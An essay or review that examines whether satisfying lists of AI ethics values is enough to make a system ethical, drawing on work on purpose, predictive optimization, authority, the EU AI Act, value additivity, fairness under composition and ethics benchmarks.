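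In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum seems more categorical, calling any requirements for trustworthy AI "necessary but not sufficient" for human-centred AI. Dignum's reason is that developers have to interpret each requirement, such as transparency, for the setting in which people will use the system. Someone who thinks meeting each value is enough could agree, as long as assessors do the interpreting before they decide whether a value is met. That view is harder to reconcile with Dignum's other claim, that an AI artefact doesn't need to be ethical at all because only the people and institutions around it can take responsibility. If so, anyone who certifies a model by itself is assessing the wrong thing.

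### Purpose

Cohn's *In A Different Code* (2020) applies the mulching argument to a more realistic example, in which officials use AI to detain migrant children away from their parents more efficiently. Cohn asks whether it really matters how fair, accountable and transparent such a system is. It probably matters a little, because a version full of errors would be worse. But if separating the children is wrong, improving the system in those three respects doesn't make it right.

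Cohn argues that people are being ethical if they use AI to level the playing field and help the worst off, and that otherwise the result is at best amoral. An assessor does need to judge a system's purpose, but a good purpose isn't enough to make the system ethical, because this test, like a short list of values, leaves out other things that matter. A system that finds poor people who are owed benefits has an excellent purpose, but it could publish their medical records in the process. Purposes can also be hard to judge. Cohn suggests that traffic systems should favour buses and pedestrians over private cars, then wonders how many of the delayed drivers are disabled or in insecure jobs.

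The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan applies the argument to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts use it when deciding whom to detain before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether, if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, it would be just to lock people up for crimes they might commit. Critics of the practice argue that it fails to respect people as responsible agents. Narayanan argues that the focus on disparities has drawn attention away from this objection, whether or not it is correct.

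Narayanan's other main example is software for screening job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would favour no group in the long run, so it could easily pass a bias audit despite being useless. Narayanan thinks that making people perform for such a machine demeans them. This is a strong objection to relying on bias audits but a weaker one to using longer lists of values, since NIST, for example, treats validity as a basic requirement.

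### Predictions, decisions and their effects

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, also argues that a whole class of systems fails to do what it is for. It defines the class by three features: the developers use machine learning, the model predicts something about an individual's future, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. The bank's lending model has all three. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and studied eight important ones closely, including COMPAS and the American lender Upstart. They identify seven flaws that they think better engineering can't remove.

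| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A lender charges more because it predicts default, and the higher cost makes default more likely |
| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicts their healthcare costs, not their needs |
| The training data don't match the people judged | Upstart has default data only on people who got a loan |
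| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs does about as well as COMPAS, which has access to 137 |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants |
| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, many of them because of incorrect data that they couldn't challenge |
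| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have made a transplant likelier for patients whose kidneys failed younger |

To show how the flaws work together, Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces the minimum driving age with a model's estimate of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more licensed teenage drivers. But wealth and neighbourhood strongly predict risk, so the system disadvantages poorer families and some racial groups. Families move to richer areas to get a better score. Teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the early gains. Those who fail face bullying and can't appeal effectively, because nobody can explain the decision to them.

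Tests of the model before launch would have revealed the disparity, but not the house moves, the overconfidence or the bullying. Those three are effects of using the model, so someone has to look for them where it is used. The drop in Black borrowers' expected credit scores under the simulated lending rule is a quantified example of the same kind of effect.

Wang and colleagues report concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of flaw and system, though some of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or from their own reasoning. They chose the eight systems for their importance and adequate documentation, not at random, so the evidence is much stronger for these eight than for predictive systems in general.

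Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a predictive optimization system avoids the flaws before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. In their 2023 draft, they describe all such systems as "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they drop that phrase and write that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

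Those terms are accuracy, fairness and efficiency, the benefits that developers advertise. This helps defenders of lists, because a system that is inaccurate or unfair doesn't meet every value and so isn't a counterexample to the claim that meeting them all is enough. But the usual measures can miss these failures. A bank can show that its model predicts default accurately, but to learn whether its decisions do any good, it would have to follow borrowers for years and compare them with similar people it had treated differently. Wang and colleagues also set aside objections to whole institutions, such as the criminal justice system, because individual decision-makers can't act on them. An accurate, fair and efficient COMPAS would meet their minimum conditions, but Narayanan's question about pretrial detention would remain open.

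It's also fair to compare a predictive system with its alternatives. Human judgement is inconsistent and often biased, and simple rules can be crude. Wang and colleagues accept this, and say a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. They also require less justification when the stakes are low, when people can go elsewhere, and when the decision offers an opportunity instead of imposing a burden. By these standards, a lender with many competitors needs less justification than a court, but still needs quite a lot if its competitors all use the same model.

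### Authority

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) begins the argument for judging authority by defining power over someone as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs and desires when they can't do the same to you. AI often increases this power. For example, a lender can use software that disables a leased car as soon as the driver misses a payment. The driver owes no more than before, but the lender has more power over them because it no longer has to rely on slow and uncertain debt collection.

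According to Lazar, exercising power over people always needs justification, even if the results are good, because it can limit their freedom, places some people above others, and can prevent a community from shaping its own life. Good results may outweigh these objections, but to remove them, the people with power must also use it in the right way and have the right to use it. Lazar calls these three requirements the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

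The "how" standard, procedural legitimacy, limits power to what its purpose requires. It also requires that people can know the rules in advance, see the reasons for a decision against them, and challenge it. The "who" standard is proper authority. For Lazar, this usually comes from authorisation by the people subject to the power, typically through democratic processes. In a lecture handout, Lazar describes Facebook's Oversight Board as procedurally legitimate but lacking authority, and Australia's asylum policy as having proper authority but not being legitimate.

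Lazar's most relevant example is the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. These apps would have been most useful to health officials in combination with manual tracing, but that might have required a central database of who had met whom. To work well on most phones, the apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy better but couldn't support manual tracing. Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made this choice instead of the companies, but doesn't claim that the companies struck the wrong balance.

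An auditor with a list of values could easily have approved that protocol, since it was unusually good for privacy. A better test of the software would not have helped, because Lazar's complaint is about who made the decision. It would disappear if a health ministry had chosen exactly the same code. Two identical systems can therefore differ in whether whoever chose them had the authority to do so.

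A defender could, in principle, add authority to the list. Lazar criticizes advocates of AI principles who imply that only acceptable goals matter, and some lists do better. Several of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues surveyed include a right to appeal, which belongs to the "how" standard. But none of their eleven principles is about who has the right to decide, so authority would be a real addition. Adding it would also change the assessor's job, because checking whether a company has proper authority is closer to constitutional law than to software testing.

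Lazar's view also changes what transparency is for, because the refused applicant is not the only person who needs an explanation. In the 2022 paper, Lazar argues that members of the political community must be able to tell whether those who hold power over them use it legitimately and with authority. A bank could send every applicant a clear letter and still not give the public enough information to judge its lending as a whole.

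Lazar acknowledges that the authority standard has limits. Sometimes the only way to do the right thing is to act without authority, for example when those who have it are set on something terrible. Some choices, such as deeply personal ones about relationships, are ours to make without anyone's permission. Private lending seems to fall in between. Banks choose how to lend their own money, but their decisions together affect who can buy a home or start a business, so it's unclear how much public authorisation they need. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) also holds that society should not simply eliminate algorithmic power, and that people can exercise it properly if they meet all three standards.

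### Ruling out a purpose in advance

Corrêa and Mönig's rule is to terminate any "unacceptable" system, and assessors could extend it to other kinds of use. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a two-stage assessment. Assessors first exclude any use that, for example, seriously infringes fundamental rights, breaks the law, or gives people no independent way to get errors corrected. High scores elsewhere can't compensate for failing this stage, and missing evidence doesn't count as a pass. Assessors then compare the remaining options on criteria such as performance, errors by group and the quality of explanations.

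The Forbidden-Boundary Principle extends the idea to AI agents, which act on their own. Ahn takes the image from Genesis, where Adam may eat from every tree in the garden but one. People decide in advance what an agent may never do, and these limits take priority over its performance. A separate monitor checks each action before the agent can carry it out, then allows it, holds it for review or stops it. An agent that handles a company's accounts, for example, couldn't send money to an outside account without explicit authorisation. Ahn has not yet built the system or run any experiments.

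The main rule forbids AI from causing gross harm "autonomously and outside of its authorized authority". Logan-Nolan's drones have their owner's full authorisation, so the rule, read literally, wouldn't stop them. The rights screening in the first stage would stop them, which suggests that the screening matters more than the monitor. Someone must then decide which rights to include in the screening, and Ahn requires each prohibition to rest on a legitimate authority, so Lazar's "who" question arises again. Ahn doesn't claim that passing both stages is enough, and warns against treating "just AI" as a fixed label for a product.

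The EU's AI Act already rules out some uses of AI in this way. Article 5 lists prohibited practices, the first eight of which have been banned since February 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). These eight include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting that people will commit crimes based solely on their profile or personality, and building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. Context matters even here, since employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

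The EU added two prohibitions to its AI Act in 2026. It adopted the amendment on 8 July, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The other covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

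A "nudification" app is illegal if the people in the pictures haven't consented, even if it works equally well on everybody, stores nothing and labels every image as AI-generated. A defender of lists might plausibly answer that consent belongs under autonomy or privacy, so a good list would have flagged the app anyway. But Article 5 also makes the lack of consent decisive, whatever the app's other merits.

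Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new prohibitions apply both to systems designed to produce such material and to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. The maker of a general image generator could therefore break the law without intending anyone to use it this way. So assessors have to consider a system's design and likely effects as well as its intended purpose.

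The contents of Article 5, like those of NIST's framework, depend on who has the power to edit it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the nudification ban wasn't in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025, but was added by the Council and the European Parliament. The digital rights network EDRi considers the harms real but the process rushed. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) also criticises the continued export of AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. Such a system does the same thing to people outside the EU as to people inside it, so exporting it is no more ethical than using it at home.

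## The case that values change one another in combination

Even someone who had completed the list, with purpose, effects, authority and everything else that matters, would still have to work out how the items combine. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, treats finding the morally relevant factors and determining how they interact as separate tasks. If you can save a drowning person only by stealing a boat, you can list both the rescue and the theft and still not know whether to take the boat.

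An assessor who checks each value separately could reach the wrong verdict, even with a complete list, if what one value contributes to making a system ethical depends on the others. On the simplest view, there is no such dependence and the contributions add up.

### Adding the values up

Additivity is the view that the overall value of something is the sum of separate contributions from its features:

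V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

Here V is the overall value and each v is the contribution of one feature. The important condition is that each v depends on its own feature and on nothing else. To see how this works, take some invented numbers. A system gets +2 for fairness, +1 for transparency, +1 for privacy and −10 for an evil purpose:

2 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −6

This system scores +4 on a list that contains only fairness, transparency and privacy, so it is a counterexample to the claim that those three values are enough. The result is still consistent with additivity, because the sum is negative when purpose is included. The mulching satire is likewise an objection to short lists, not to adding up scores.

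Additivity implies that fairness improves every system by the same amount, which we can test. An unfair version of the evil system scores 0 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, so making it fair improves it by 2, just as it would a bank. To refute additivity, we need a system that fairness doesn't improve, or even makes worse.

A non-additive rule could allow for such a system. Write f for fairness, t for transparency, p for privacy and g for purpose:

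V = (s × f) + t + p + g

where s is 1 for most systems but −1 for a system that persecutes people. The table compares the two rules for transparent, private systems, with +10 for a good purpose.

| System | Additive rule | Non-additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good purpose, fair | 14 | 14 |
| Good purpose, unfair | 12 | 12 |
| Persecution, fair | −6 | −10 |
| Persecution, unfair | −8 | −8 |

No fixed score for fairness can produce the right-hand column, because fairness adds 2 when the purpose is good and subtracts 2 when the purpose is persecution. The rules give the same result for every system with a good purpose, so an auditor who has only assessed ordinary lenders would have no evidence about which rule is correct.

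### Face recognition in a persecuting state

Here is a case in which meeting a value seems to make matters worse. A state uses cameras to find and detain members of a minority. Its software correctly identifies 95% of people from the majority but only 60% of people from the minority, because the engineers trained it mostly on majority faces. If 1,000 members of the minority walk past the cameras, the police find 600 of them. The engineers then collect more photographs of the minority, and the rate rises to 95%. The software now identifies both groups equally well, which is a standard measure of fairness, and the police find 950 people. (These numbers are invented too.)

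The same repair would be welcome at an airport passport gate, because members of the minority would no longer have to queue for a manual check while everyone else walked through. The engineers could use the same photographs and get the same test results in both places.

To state this pattern exactly, suppose we ask only whether members of the minority are safe from wrongful arrest, and consider two factors: whether the software recognises them well (x₁) and whether the state uses it to protect them (x₂). Each factor is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Roughly, the minority is safe if both answers are yes or both are no. When both are no, the state is persecuting them, but its poor software often misses them. If the state is protective but the software is poor, the police arrest the wrong people.

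The philosopher Geoff Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, explains why no weighted sum fits a pattern of this kind. We would need weights w₁ and w₂ for which the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least zero when the minority is safe and below zero when it is not:

- Recognised and protected: w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- Recognised and persecuted: w₁ − w₂ < 0
- Not recognised but protected: −w₁ + w₂ < 0
- Not recognised and persecuted: −w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

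Adding the two middle lines gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

### Organic unities

G. E. Moore gave the classic argument against simply adding values in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). In Moore's example, being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable, but the object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it. Consciousness alone doesn't account for the difference either, because some conscious experiences are worth almost nothing even when there is nothing wrong with the object. So the experience of beauty is worth far more than the object's value plus the value of consciousness. Moore called a whole "organic" when its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

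Moore also insisted that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it. To think otherwise would be like concluding that each stone is two because there are two stones. On this view, fairness keeps its +2 in the persecuting state, but the combination of fairness and persecution adds a further −4. The total is 2 + 1 + 1 − 10 − 4 = −10, the same as under the non-additive rule.

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, discusses a well-known example from Moore and Franz Brentano in which something good seems to make a whole worse. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad. If we simply add them up, a spectator's enjoyment of someone's suffering improves the situation, but most people think it makes things worse. In the same way, simple addition implies that if a state is going to persecute a minority, it should at least use software that recognises them as accurately as it recognises everyone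 else.

Not every proposed organic unity is convincing. Some philosophers think a life that gets steadily better is worth more than one that gets steadily worse, even if the days in each have the same total value. As Heathwood explains, critics reply that we may be mistaking the good effects of improvement and variety, such as preventing boredom, for value in the pattern itself. A similar reply could apply to face recognition, where the repair has an obvious bad effect.

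### Comparing cases that differ in one respect

Kagan's earlier paper, *The additive fallacy* (1988), attacks a method of argument that tacitly relies on additivity. The most famous example of the method comes from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

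According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan replies that this follows only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every such pair of cases. That in turn assumes that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of what the separate factors contribute. One of Kagan's objections is that other pairs give the opposite result. In Philippa Foot's rescue cases, for example, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning may leave one person elsewhere to die, but may not run over someone trapped on the road to reach the five. If we trusted both pairs, we would have to conclude that killing is worse than letting die and also that it isn't.

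Kagan also asks why we should add the factors instead of, say, multiplying them. If we multiply them and one is zero, the others make no difference to the result, so a factor could matter enormously in one case and not at all in another.

One could blame our judgements instead of the method. Hill does this in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* for conflicting pairs of cases of killing and letting die, arguing that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken and that we need to explain the mistake. That may be right about killing, but it looks less promising for face recognition, where we would have to believe either that the repair does no good at the airport or that it does some good when the persecuting state uses the system.

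Auditors use much the same method as Rachels when they compare two versions of a model that differ only in fairness. If reducing the gap in approval rates improves the bank's lending, that is good evidence about the bank, and probably about similar banks. It is evidence about AI systems in general only if fairness contributes the same amount everywhere.

### Holism about reasons

Unlike Moore, Jonathan Dancy allows a feature's contribution itself to change. Holism about reasons is the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) collects Dancy's main examples. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if you stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks I have no such reason, not even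 a weak one that the library's claim outweighs.

If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you've taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it *isn't* red. Dancy argues that reasons for belief, everyday practical reasons and aesthetic reasons all work this way, so it would be incredible if moral reasons did not. Berker doubts that everyone agrees even about belief, because many philosophers would say that the way something looks is never a basic reason by itself.

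Dancy calls such an influence an enabler if it lets a feature count as a reason, a disabler if it stops the feature from counting, and an intensifier if it makes the feature count for more. Persecution disables the reason that equal recognition normally provides, or even reverses it. A short appeal deadline could intensify a bank's reason to explain its refusals quickly.

Lists can still be useful if holism is true. Schroeder points out in *A Matter of Principle* (2007) that a rule without exceptions could specify when a feature is a reason in favour, when it is a reason against, and when it is neither. The non-additive rule for face recognition is a simple example. An assessor could use a checklist with the instruction "count fairness in the system's favour unless the system persecutes people". The assessor would then have to check for persecution before interpreting the fairness result,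 so the items would no longer be independent.

Dancy's own version of holism is more radical, because he also doubts that anyone can write down rules for combining reasons into a verdict. The absence of such rules would be a much bigger problem for lists. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Berker's objection that if there is no finite way to state how reasons combine, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" of an action means.

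In his half of Cullity and Holton's paper, Garrett Cullity defends a more moderate view, that some considerations count for something in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. That seems a sensible starting point for AI. Equal error rates could count differently in different systems, even if the fact that a system kills innocent people always counts against it.

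### Did the state meet the value at all?

The most natural defence of additivity is to redescribe the value so that only its worthwhile form counts. Cullity gives the example of enjoyment. Enjoying an activity is usually a reason to do it, but a sadist's enjoyment of cruelty is not a reason to be cruel. Holists conclude that enjoyment is sometimes a reason and sometimes isn't. Their opponents say the real reason is that the person would enjoy the activity *non-sadistically*, even though this would be an odd reason to give for going to the pub.

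There are several arguments for treating the qualification as part of the reason. One is that a fact can be a reason to do something only if it is enough to ensure that there is a reason to do it. Enjoyment alone isn't enough, as the sadist shows. Joseph Raz argues that a reason is whatever counts in an action's favour, so anything that explains why one enjoyable act is worth doing and another isn't must be part of the reasons for or against acting. Roger Crisp argues that the ultimate reasons are considerations such as cruelty and justice, each of which always counts in the same direction. Cullity thinks all of these arguments fail. His reply starts from how people explain actions, which depends on what they expect to be normal.

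Redescription seems plausible for face recognition, because few people would call the repaired system fair to the minority. The state has passed a test for equal recognition without treating the minority as equals. If fairness means treating people as equals, the +2 never belonged in the sum.

Under this defence, however, an assessor can't tell from the error rates alone whether the state has met fairness. The assessor also has to know what the state does with the people it recognises. That brings back the nearly trivial version of the sufficiency claim, in which the assessor judges the values together.

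Heathwood describes a related way to defend adding up values, which is to deny that the simple parts have any value. On Michael Zimmerman's view, merely being pleased is too incomplete a state to be good or bad, because its value depends on what the person is pleased about. Equal error rates could be incomplete in the same way, with no value to add until someone specified what the system was for.

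The number of qualifications a value needs also matters. Dancy worries that they will multiply until each reason includes almost everything about the situation and so becomes useless for deciding what to do. Berker replies that it is difficult to think of more than three or four for any of Dancy's cases. For face recognition, a few questions about purpose, authority and the right to object would probably cover most of what matters. An assessor could answer them, but a supplier testing the software in a laboratory could not.

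### Counting the detentions separately

Additivists can also leave fairness at +2 and point out that the repair led to 350 more detentions, which are a separate harm. If those detentions count for −1,000, the system has become much worse even though fairness still adds +2.

Keeling accepts that replies of this kind work against simple counterexamples. One such case is a bomb that explodes only if exactly one of two villains reaches a switch. We can't work out when to panic from a weighted sum of "the first villain gets through" and "the second villain gets through". But the ultimate reason to panic is that the bomb will kill us, and the villains matter only because of how they affect the bomb. Likewise, accurate recognition might matter only because of what happens to the people the software recognises.

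We can test this reply by holding the harm fixed. Suppose the state has only 600 prison places and detains 600 members of the minority whether or not the engineers repair the software. If equal recognition always contributes +2, the repair must make the persecution at least slightly better, because the software now recognises the victims as well as it recognises everyone else. That is hard to believe. So the extra detentions can explain why the repair makes things worse, but not why equal recognition does no good when the number of detentions stays the same.

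An additivist can avoid this by giving equal recognition no value of its own and counting only the harms and benefits it leads to. This position is consistent, but it makes equal recognition, a common item on AI ethics lists, a stand-in for those effects. An assessor who relies on the stand-in will go wrong when equal recognition does not have its usual effects.

Keeling's further argument doesn't depend on unusual examples. Suppose two values have equal weight, and missing one counts against a system exactly as much as meeting it counts in favour. A system that meets one and misses the other scores zero. If zero is a pass, either value is enough, and if zero is a fail, the system needs both. Keeling argues that there are real cases of both kinds, so an additive rule with a single pass mark gets some of them wrong. Keeling also argues that no plausible modification of the rule, such as adjusting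 it to suit the case, avoids the problem.

### Fixed contributions without a sum

Additivity is the view that each factor makes the same contribution whatever else is true, and that the verdict is the sum of those contributions. Kagan suggested that we could give up either claim. In *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (2011), Luke Robinson looks for a way to keep the contributions fixed and give up only the claim that the verdict is their sum.

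For example, the verdict could be the lowest of the scores. The persecuting state then gets −10 whether or not its software is fair, which is the right result in the case of the 600 prison places. Fairness still scores +2, but it can't offset persecution.

However, this rule never allows fairness to make a system worse. A rule that did would have to lower the total because of a positive contribution, and it is unclear in what sense that contribution would still be positive. Robinson argues that anyone who defends such a rule must explain what a contribution is in a way that makes this coherent, and considers whether the ethics of W. D. Ross can provide that explanation. Ross held that duties such as gratitude always count, although other duties can outweigh them. Moore can partly answer the problem, because he takes a part's value to be the value it has by itself. But that doesn't tell an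 assessor how much better or worse the part makes the whole, which is what the assessor needs to know.

### How much depends on additivity?

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) asks whether the dispute matters as much as philosophers have assumed. Moore's account of the persecuting state leaves fairness at +2 and subtracts 4 for the combination, whereas Dancy's can change fairness to −2. Both give a total of −10, so the accounts may differ only in how they divide it up. Brown argues that additivity is significant only when the parts are "complete", meaning they can exist independently. A tabletop can exist without a table, for example, but nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red.

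A system's fairness seems more like redness than like a tabletop, because it can't exist by itself. A system can't be fair without also doing something to somebody. If Brown is right, assessors don't need to decide whether fairness keeps its value in a state that persecutes people, as long as they judge the whole system correctly.

An assessor could make the numbers add up by listing "fair and persecuting" as a separate item worth −4, but that doesn't restore the simple checklist, because someone would first have to notice that this combination matters. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the length of the list. Eleven principles form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, and nobody has checked them all.

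### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

The components of an AI system, unlike its features, can often exist independently. A bank might buy one model to check applicants' incomes and another to check their credit histories, and could run either alone. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that combining components that are fair in isolation doesn't necessarily make a fair system.

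Two tests that are each fair can be unfair when combined. Suppose each test passes half of group A and half of group B, so each is fair by the standard of equal pass rates. In group A, the same people pass both tests. In group B, passing one test is unrelated to passing the other. If people must pass both tests, half of group A will pass but only a quarter of group B, which is unfair by the same standard.

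| Group | Pass the income test | Pass the credit test | Pass both | Pass at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

If the bank lends only to people who pass both tests, it approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, a disparate-impact ratio of 0.5, far below the usual minimum of 0.8. If it lends to anyone who passes at least one, group A is at a disadvantage instead, with a ratio of 0.67. The groups could differ in this way if group B included many recent immigrants, some with good salaries but no local credit history and others with a good local credit history but low salaries.

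Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components that look unfair separately can make a fair system. Suppose one test passes 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and another passes 40% of group A and 80% of group B. If the results are independent within each group, 32% of each group pass both, so a process that requires both tests approves the two groups at the same rate. An auditor who rejected each test for its unequal pass rates would have rejected that process too.

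Privacy guarantees are easier to combine. If the bank runs two noisy analyses of the same customers' data, one with ε = 1 and the other with ε = 2, the results together satisfy the guarantee with ε = 3. An engineer can therefore calculate a limit on the total privacy loss from the limits for each analysis. No similar calculation works for equal pass rates, because the combined result depends on which people pass both tests.

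This is only a parallel to Moore's and Dancy's arguments, because it concerns a single value, measured the same way throughout, and an additivist can accept it by giving the whole lending process one fairness score. But it is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about persecution. Even if the suppliers of the two tests each truthfully certified their own test as fair, the bank would still have to check who gets a loan to know whether the combined process is fair.

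## The case that there is no overall standing to establish

An assessor who examines the bank's whole lending process and allows for how values interact still assumes there is an overall verdict to reach. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark is a dataset plus a metric, such as a set of labelled photographs and the percentage that a model labels correctly.

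Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Players decide whether a car should spare passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, humans or pets. A developer could treat the players' answers as a dataset and score a car's software by how closely its choices match them.

LaCroix and Luccioni object that this score would measure agreement with one group's opinions. Even if most players want a car to spare the young, it doesn't follow that the car should. Moral dilemmas are also a poor source of test questions, because philosophers design them to have no right answer. A company whose car scored well could still advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's, which LaCroix and Luccioni liken to misinformation.

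Other critics are less pessimistic. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin question the validity of one of the most-cited ethics benchmarks for language models. But they conclude that a clear understanding of ethics is key to creating a valid one, which suggests they think a valid benchmark is possible.

### Is there anything to measure?

A benchmark needs a set of correct answers, or ground truth. In ethics, these would have to be moral facts, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Moral realists believe "murder is wrong" is true whatever anyone thinks of it. Emotivists believe it expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. Error theorists believe all such claims are false, because there are no objective values for them to describe. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take sides, but they argue that developers of ethics benchmarks assume realism without defending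 it, and that such benchmarks are impossible if realism is false.

If there are no moral facts, a developer could collect accurate data on people's preferences or conventions, but not on morality. One could object that engineers can train a model to recognise unicorns, although unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that this works because people agree on what a unicorn looks like.

This is a good argument against presenting an ethics score as if it were a temperature reading, but a weaker one against overall verdicts in particular, because it applies equally to the separate ethical verdicts. If there are no moral facts, it isn't a fact that the bank treats refused applicants unfairly. Many people who reject moral realism also still make moral judgements, including overall ones, and give reasons for them.

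LaCroix and Luccioni add that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if realism were true. A system in use can face endlessly many situations, and test data will always lack some of the rare ones. A chess program might lose a game because of an unfamiliar position, but a driver could die on an unfamiliar road. This seriously limits testing, but a lending system can still be unethical in ways that no test has revealed, just as a bridge can be unsafe in a storm that no engineer has simulated. The problem also affects tests of single values, since a model that is fair to the applicants in the test data may be unfair to unusual ones.

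In their 2022 draft, LaCroix and Luccioni call the question of how ethical a system's decisions are "incoherent". In the version published in 2025, they call it question-begging at best and incoherent at worst. The newer wording seems right, because an assessor who asks the question assumes a moral standard but can defend that assumption.

### Whose values?

LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values, which they regard as "unambiguously relative", meaning that values always belong to someone. In the draft, they suggest that researchers make claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". A bank might state that its model aligns with its regulator's standards of fairness and privacy in consumer lending. Readers could then ask who chose those standards and whether they cover what matters to borrowers, which is much harder if the bank only calls its model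 ethical.

But such claims can be true of terrible systems. The fictional company that sells configurable mulching software could fill in the form perfectly, because its model selects victims in line with each community's values. Someone still has to ask the ethical question of whether those values are any good. LaCroix and Luccioni want the statement to make criticism possible, and it does this well, but critics need ethical standards of their own.

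They also allow researchers to call a model "ethical", but only if the researchers explicitly define what they mean, and other people can still criticise the definition. A certificate with published criteria could meet that condition.

### Values without a common scale

Someone who believes in moral facts may still doubt that they add up to an overall verdict. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in the New Statesman (2021) that AI designers mistakenly treat values like lengths or weights. In her view, there is no common unit for measuring both the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding your newborn child.

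The lack of a unit doesn't rule out a ranking, since we may know that one thing is better without knowing by how much. A more radical claim is that some things are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main argument for this using an example from Joseph Raz. Someone has to choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice. But a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the two careers weren't equally good.

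The same argument applies to lenders. Suppose one lender deletes applicants' data after 30 days but explains refusals in a single sentence, while another keeps the data for years and explains refusals in detail. Neither seems more ethical. If the first lender cuts its 30 days to 29, it improves slightly, but that hardly settles which lender is better.

Chang thinks that such things can still be comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that they are still comparable, Chang describes a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang argues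 that one small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all rest on the mistaken assumption that there are only three relations.

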